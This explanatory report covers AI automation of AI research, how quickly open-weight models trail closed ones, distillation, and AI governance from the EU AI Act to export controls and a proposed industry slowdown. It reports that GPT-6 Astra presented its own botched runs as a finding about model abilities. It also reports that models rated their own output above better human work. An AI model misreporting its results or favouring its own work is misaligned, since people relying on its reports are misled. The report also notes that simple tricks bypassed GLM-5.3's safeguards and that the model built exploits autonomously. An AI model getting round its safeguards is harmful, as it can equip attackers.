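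The models were also weak at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

### Research without a clear score

Researchers at AI companies often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, or from slightly better than the expert to about half as efficient. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison with the experts was also unfair to the model, since the experts could see their scores.

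*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how six models did on work normally done by Epoch AI's own staff, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Epoch judged the models by the same standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that it could safely hand the task to AI. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

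The missing 35 per cent can involve mistakes in both running an experiment and interpreting it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who had to find this mistake might not save much time by delegating the work.

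Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results.

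The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research, because the company's own models did the rating. The bias may matter less there, however, since much of Anthropic's research consists of training runs and code, which are easier to score than the public writing and chart design that Epoch's staff do.

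Two smaller tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing a question than at designing a study. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked whether Claude Fable 5 picked the same proposal from each pair as experienced researchers. It agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both tests rely on people's opinions about what is worth studying, and those opinions could be wrong.

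The best models are becoming harder to measure. METR tests how long a task a model can complete, and Mythos Preview's result was 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

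### Why experts read the same data differently

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, tried to explain why better data might not end the disagreement. They summarise a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

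| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement makes the next one easier, and people's role shrinks towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but further advances become too hard and progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | The tasks that AI can't do limit the speed of the whole process |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new tasks that only people can do |

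The early stages look much the same in all four scenarios. Claude's rising share of Anthropic's code, for instance, is consistent with each of them. It could be the start of an explosion, with a growing part of the work already automated. It could also be that AI is finishing the tasks that are easy to describe and check, and that the difficult ones will then limit the overall speed of research, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

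Bad results don't settle the matter either. At the time of the workshop, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One side could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, and the other as a software problem that better tools would soon fix. Similarly, the poor judgement in Epoch's results could be a lasting bottleneck, or just the next weakness that a few more months of training will remove.

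Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If this is right, AI could greatly speed up research while people still choose the direction. But progress would still be limited by how quickly people can choose directions and check results, so the argument supports a large speed-up better than it supports an intelligence explosion.

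Toner and colleagues suggest several kinds of company data that would help distinguish the pictures. One is how a company divides its compute between experiments designed by people and by AI, which shows how much its leaders trust AI's judgement. Another is whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would support the expanding pie picture. A growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells would suggest that automation had become an important competitive advantage. Companies rarely have to disclose any of this.

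### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

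The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Mathematics is a better guide to AI research the more of that research can be scored cheaply. A computer can check a proof, but a company may need an expensive training run to learn whether an idea works at full scale. The evidence from TasteVal supports Patel where experiments are small and the score is clear. Epoch's tests give more support to Erdil, though they cover models that their developers will soon replace.

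Forecasts of this kind can also shift a lot when one input changes. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that improvements in research taste alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that research taste would improve as fast in a company's large experiments as it did on a single chip.

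Patel and Erdil disagree by many years about when AI will be able to do everything an expert can. But even Erdil's estimate implies a one-in-five chance that AI will outperform every human expert in little more than two years. Governments often take about that long to pass a major law and bring it into force.

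## Measurements of how quickly AI capabilities spread

When one company develops a dangerous capability first, the time others have to prepare depends on how the capability spreads. It can spread in four ways.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient needs | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Chips to run it on, owned or rented | Nothing about copies people have already made |
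| Theft or leak | The whole model, perhaps without the software around it | A way in, then chips to run it on | Warn others and improve its security |
| Distillation | An imitation of some of the model's abilities | A model to train and many of the stronger model's answers | Block suspicious accounts |
| Independent development | A different model of similar ability | Researchers, data and many more chips | Keep its own methods secret |

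Published weights are the easiest route to study, because anyone can test the model and look up its release date. Theft is the hardest to study because it can stay hidden. The Llama-1 leak became known because copies appeared on public websites, but a government that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens when everyone trains their own models. A developer's money buys a number of computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

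performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations the investment buys and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. Training a program to classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

As a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. Rich developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier level.

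Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and that cost falls by a factor of four each year. This is roughly what happens if algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. The last three columns show what each developer's newest model would have cost to train at today's prices.

| Time | Cost of the capability | Company spending $100 million | Start-up spending $5 million | Research group spending $100,000 |
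|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| After 1 year | $25 million | $400 million | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| After 2 years | $6.3 million | $1.6 billion | $80 million | $1.6 million |
| After 3 years | $1.6 million | $6.4 billion | $320 million | $6.4 million |
| After 5 years | $0.1 million | $102 billion | $5.1 billion | $102 million |

The start-up gets the capability after about 2.2 years and the research group after five. In general,

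years to catch up = log(ratio of the two budgets) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The company still spends 20 times as much as the start-up, so its lead in years stays the same. If the company doubled its budget to $200 million, the start-up would need about 2.7 years to match the new model.

Leading developers have increased their spending and no longer share all their methods, and both changes lengthen the lag before others catch up. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. The lag is shorter for tasks where improvement stops being useful past a certain point. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company in the world now has no real advantage at that task.

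Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most, so overseeing those few would address the most severe risks for a time. They note an exception for specialised biological tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool.

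Leading developers could also use their better models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model.

### How long open-weight models trail closed ones

In the example, the research group waits five years because it trains its own model. If another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same capability, the group can use that model the same day. The number of actors with access can therefore jump in a single day, and the important delay is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

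In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model matched its score on an index of benchmarks. He counted from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

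Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It averaged over many days because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a measurement from a single date can mislead.

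The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch AI recalculated its capabilities index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This is a generous test, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

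The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tripling training compute tends to add 7 points, so the gap was equivalent to roughly 3.5 times as much training compute.

Other researchers have measured the lag on particular kinds of task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tested Mythos Preview, compared models at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test of how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public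 questions from those with private ones.

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
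| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| LessWrong post, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong post, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice as long as on public ones, which fits that explanation. Hosting companies may also account for some of the difference, since *How far behind are open models* warns that they can make open-weight models perform worse than they should.

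The lag also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on AISI's 70 short tasks. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. AISI has fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

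A benchmark also stops being informative once most models do well on it. If two models score 98 per cent, the test can't show which is better at harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses a different set of tests for each period and scores every model relative to the best of its time. By this method, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

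For catastrophic risk, the private and long-task results are probably the better guide, because an attacker needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems over many steps. The lag in biology is less certain. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use tasks. But a small lag on such tasks doesn't show that any of these models would help someone in a laboratory.

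### What unreleased models hide

All these figures count from when a closed model becomes available to test, so they exclude the time when only its developer could use it. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that companies may reach a score privately first.

Raschka counts Ergo's lag from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. But Anthropic had already given a comparable model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April. If Mythos Preview would have reached the same score then, Ergo was about eight months behind what Anthropic had, rather than six.

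The hidden part of the lag helps defenders only if someone uses it to prepare, as Project Glasswing attempted to do. About five months after the project was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this conclusion, but a US government testing centre also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable at hacking.

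After five months, the maintainers of open-source software had not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Epoch AI then tested a related danger, which arises because Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The models that anyone can download keep getting more capable, though they still lag behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi, whose weights were released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

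### The cost of running a copy

Copying a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The parameters are essentially the weights. Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight in only four bits, with some loss of quality, and Epoch AI estimates that this takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice:

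2.8 trillion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1.5 terabytes

A file of this size fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about three and a half hours. But to run the model at a reasonable speed, the weights have to be in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 48 of them. At the August 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, the cards would cost nearly $120,000, and connecting so many would be awkward. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's weights would fill 19 of those, and the model would need more memory for the text it was working on.

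Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses about 55 billion for each piece of text. This greatly reduces the amount of computation, but any of the weights may be needed next, so all of them must remain quickly accessible.

People with one gaming graphics card have to use a much smaller model. Epoch AI calculates that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, counting the memory needed for the weights, the text and other software. In August 2025, models of this size trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to particular tests.

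Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, based on a model with 35 billion parameters, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier, in April 2025. The score is uncertain by several points, but this rough comparison does not suggest that models that can run on a single graphics card had fallen further behind the leading models.

People can use open-weight models without owning the hardware, though. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, in which a model processes 100 million fragments of text, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The closed models in the comparison cost about $85. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can watch for misuse, but someone who rents chips and installs the model privately avoids most of that scrutiny.

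It is therefore fair to say that companies, governments and well-funded criminals can copy AI easily. For a person working alone at home, the best private option is a model as capable as last year's frontier models, unless they are willing to rent chips.

### Distillation and its share of the catch-up

Small experiments show that distillation can work very well. In January 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. In Epoch AI's data, the original model scored 47 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and the new one, s1-32B, scored 60. The best OpenAI model at the time scored 77, so the training closed about 40 per cent of the gap. A small model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own, much larger R1 scored 62.

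A gain on one test doesn't show that the smaller model has learned everything the larger one can do. The smaller model may have learned mainly to reason longer before answering, using knowledge it already had.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

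Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. These sources are not neutral, and their statements include no measurements.

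It is hard to settle how much distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, because a rough calculation gives different answers at different rates of algorithmic progress. An open-weight developer had to close a gap equivalent to about a 3.5-fold increase in compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would need about 14 months to close it through better algorithms alone. That is far longer than the measured lag, so the developer must have had something else, such as more chips or a stronger model to learn from. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms would be enough in about six and a half months. This is close to Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months and would leave little for distillation to explain.

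Of the two leading open-weight models, Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has far more money. Distillation from American models could have given Moonshot an advantage, but so could better researchers or a greater commitment to open-weight models.

Stopping distillation would be difficult without restricting ordinary customers, because an answer that helps a programmer can also help train another model. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lag considerably if the American official is right, but only a little if the other two sources are right.

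### Whether small developers will converge on the frontier

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that developers with modest budgets will eventually build models nearly as capable as the leaders', even if the leaders' compute keeps growing exponentially faster. Their argument relies on diminishing returns from compute. A language model learns by predicting text, and some of its errors are unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. More compute reduces only the other errors, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

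Suppose every tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the avoidable error, and the leader has 1,000 times as much compute as a small developer. If the small developer's avoidable error is 100, the leader's is about 34, a gap of 66. Once better chips and algorithms have made everyone's compute 1,000 times as effective, the small developer's error is 34 and the leader's 12, a gap of 22. This change would take five years if the cost of training fell by a factor of four each year. Even with unlimited compute, the leader could then be at most 34 ahead, because its avoidable error can't fall below zero.

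The arithmetic is sound, but a small difference in prediction error can still matter. Pilz and colleagues point out that some abilities appear suddenly as models improve, and that a slight advantage may be enough to win in a contest such as trading or a lawsuit. The same could be true of hacking a well-defended network.

The argument also assumes that all developers are training for the same fixed task. Leading companies now do much of their training by rewarding models for completing tasks, and they can keep adding new kinds of tasks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed developers could gain a clear technical advantage by training on feedback from their users. In his view, open-weight models remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming useful for new tasks. The earlier finding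 by Gundlach and others that better algorithms have often helped mainly large models also counts against convergence, because cheaper training may not benefit all developers equally.

Measurements so far show neither rapid convergence nor a growing lead. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Lambert is surprised that the leaders' much larger supply of compute has not widened their lead. He expects the long-run outcome to depend more on economics than on technical ability, since a developer that gives its weights away still has to pay for the next model.

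Trends in the lag between closed and open-weight models have been a poor basis for prediction. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Dborin's finding that the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months turned out to be the better guide. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. By a similar extrapolation, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued.

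Whether the lag ever reaches zero matters less for misuse, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack. Open-weight models will reach that level within months of the frontier, even if the leaders always stay ahead. The leaders' advantage matters more to defenders and to the balance of power between companies and countries. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier starts to advance twice as fast, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months did before.

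## The record so far of laws, restrictions and agreements

Governments and companies have now tried to govern AI often enough for their record to count as evidence. An attempt may fail because the technology is too hard to control, as Bremmer and Suleyman would predict, or because the people involved cared more about something else. If the technology is the obstacle, rules should fail even where governments agree on them, whereas political obstacles should also make governments fail at things that are technically easy.

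### Europe's separate rules for uses and models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. Developers of software that screens job applicants would have had heavy obligations, and developers of spam filters almost none. The proposal had no obvious place for the model behind ChatGPT, which was not built for one particular use. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, but the Act that passed in 2024 includes a separate set of binding rules for them.

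| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks |
| Who has most of the duties | The company that supplies the finished system | The developer of the model |
| Main duties | Risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a copyright policy |
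| Start date in the 2024 Act | August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products | August 2025 |
| Start date after the 2026 amendment | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | August 2025 |

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model has so many users or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

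Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses compute as a first filter. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that such thresholds will weaken as smaller models become more capable. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 after about 28 months, and models with it would then start to fall below the European threshold.

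The Commission can lower the threshold or add individual models to the category, for example because many businesses use them. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, and compute thresholds are attractive partly because they exempt small ones.

In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software and medical devices, by 12 to 16 months, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models had taken effect on time. This suggests that cross-domain reach was not the main difficulty, since the delayed rules covered identifiable uses in fields regulators already knew.

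Most of the delay had ordinary causes. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. AI's cross-domain reach also contributed, since the standards had to work in many sectors at once. The rules for general-purpose AI were also easier to start because they cover few companies and rely heavily on developers assessing themselves.

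In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised both kinds of rule. They argued that risk can vary more within a field than between fields. An insurer, for example, might use AI to decide claims, which is highly consequential, or to read scanned forms. They also warned against making a model's developer responsible for risks in particular settings, because the developer can't know every setting where people will use the model. The Act partly avoids the second problem by having developers report on the capabilities of the model itself.

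### Rules on AI used inside laboratories

The most important models for self-improvement may be ones that no customer has used. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, narrows this gap because signatories agree to consider whether a model could automate AI research.

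California's SB 53 directly covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state government summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

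Some companies have set their own limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model would reach it if, for example, it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic would be well short of this. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, but reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

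Neither the EU nor California limits how much of its own research a company may automate. Internal work is harder to regulate because it is secret, but California shows that a legislature can at least require disclosure. The gap in EU law has more to do with the tradition of product law than with secrecy, since product law usually applies only once a company puts a product on the market.

### Proposals to slow down together

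In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

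Anthropic considers AI harder to verify than missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more optimistic in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Both claims can be true, since a satellite can show a building and its cooling equipment but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied.

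Nobody has tried verification on this scale, and the first serious attempt at cooperation drew a lawsuit before it got that far. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers argue that when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money.

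American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives' public support for the same idea may not be enough.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A government could therefore remove much of the antitrust obstacle by setting the rules itself. Amodei had asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. In November most antitrust experts who answered a question from the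 US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, President Trump brought together a group of executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

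So far, antitrust law and disagreement have done more than the technology to prevent AI companies from slowing down together. But the technology does worsen the rivalry between them, because a lead may help a company build its next model faster. In July, senior staff at several leading companies signed a statement describing strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Export controls on chips

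The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to go further and treat such chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also report their own location and stop working if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

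They argue for controlling chips because ideas and data are hard to contain, while chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. This supports controls on training new frontier models, but it doesn't show that a given capability will always need as much compute, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount required.

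Records that track computing hardware the way uranium is tracked could help inspectors find a developer training a frontier model. They might miss the three or so ordinary servers needed to run a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, which a criminal could rent anyway. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that export controls can modestly help protect a country's lead, but think these controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

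American policy has also changed for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed the sales again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying explain these reversals better than any change in what the chips could do.

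The effect of the controls is hard to estimate. Chinese developers trail the American frontier by only a few months, but nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited chips.

### Mythos Preview and the House report

Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Mythos Preview lost much of its value after about five months, once GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), could also build complete exploits. The technology explains this outcome better than politics does, since Anthropic didn't give in to lobbying and nobody needed to steal the model.

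Zhipu was already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, according to a November 20, 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chairs concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. However, a five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and Epoch AI still measured a gap of six to seven months in hacking in October.

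The chairs also describe a real attack in late September and early October, when someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals can use open-weight models against large institutions, though the attacker might have succeeded without one, and stealing from banks is far from a catastrophe.

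Most of the committees' seven-month investigation concerned ordinary businesses. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all used Chinese models, which were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs compare this with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect AI to be harder to remove, because people can download, alter and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

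Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Such a list would help a company find a faulty model quickly, but these measures would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

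The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models and warned about economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Giving away more capable models would be an odd response if dissemination were their main concern. Economic rivalry explains most of the programme, though copies of models really are difficult to trace.

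### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On November 9, 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

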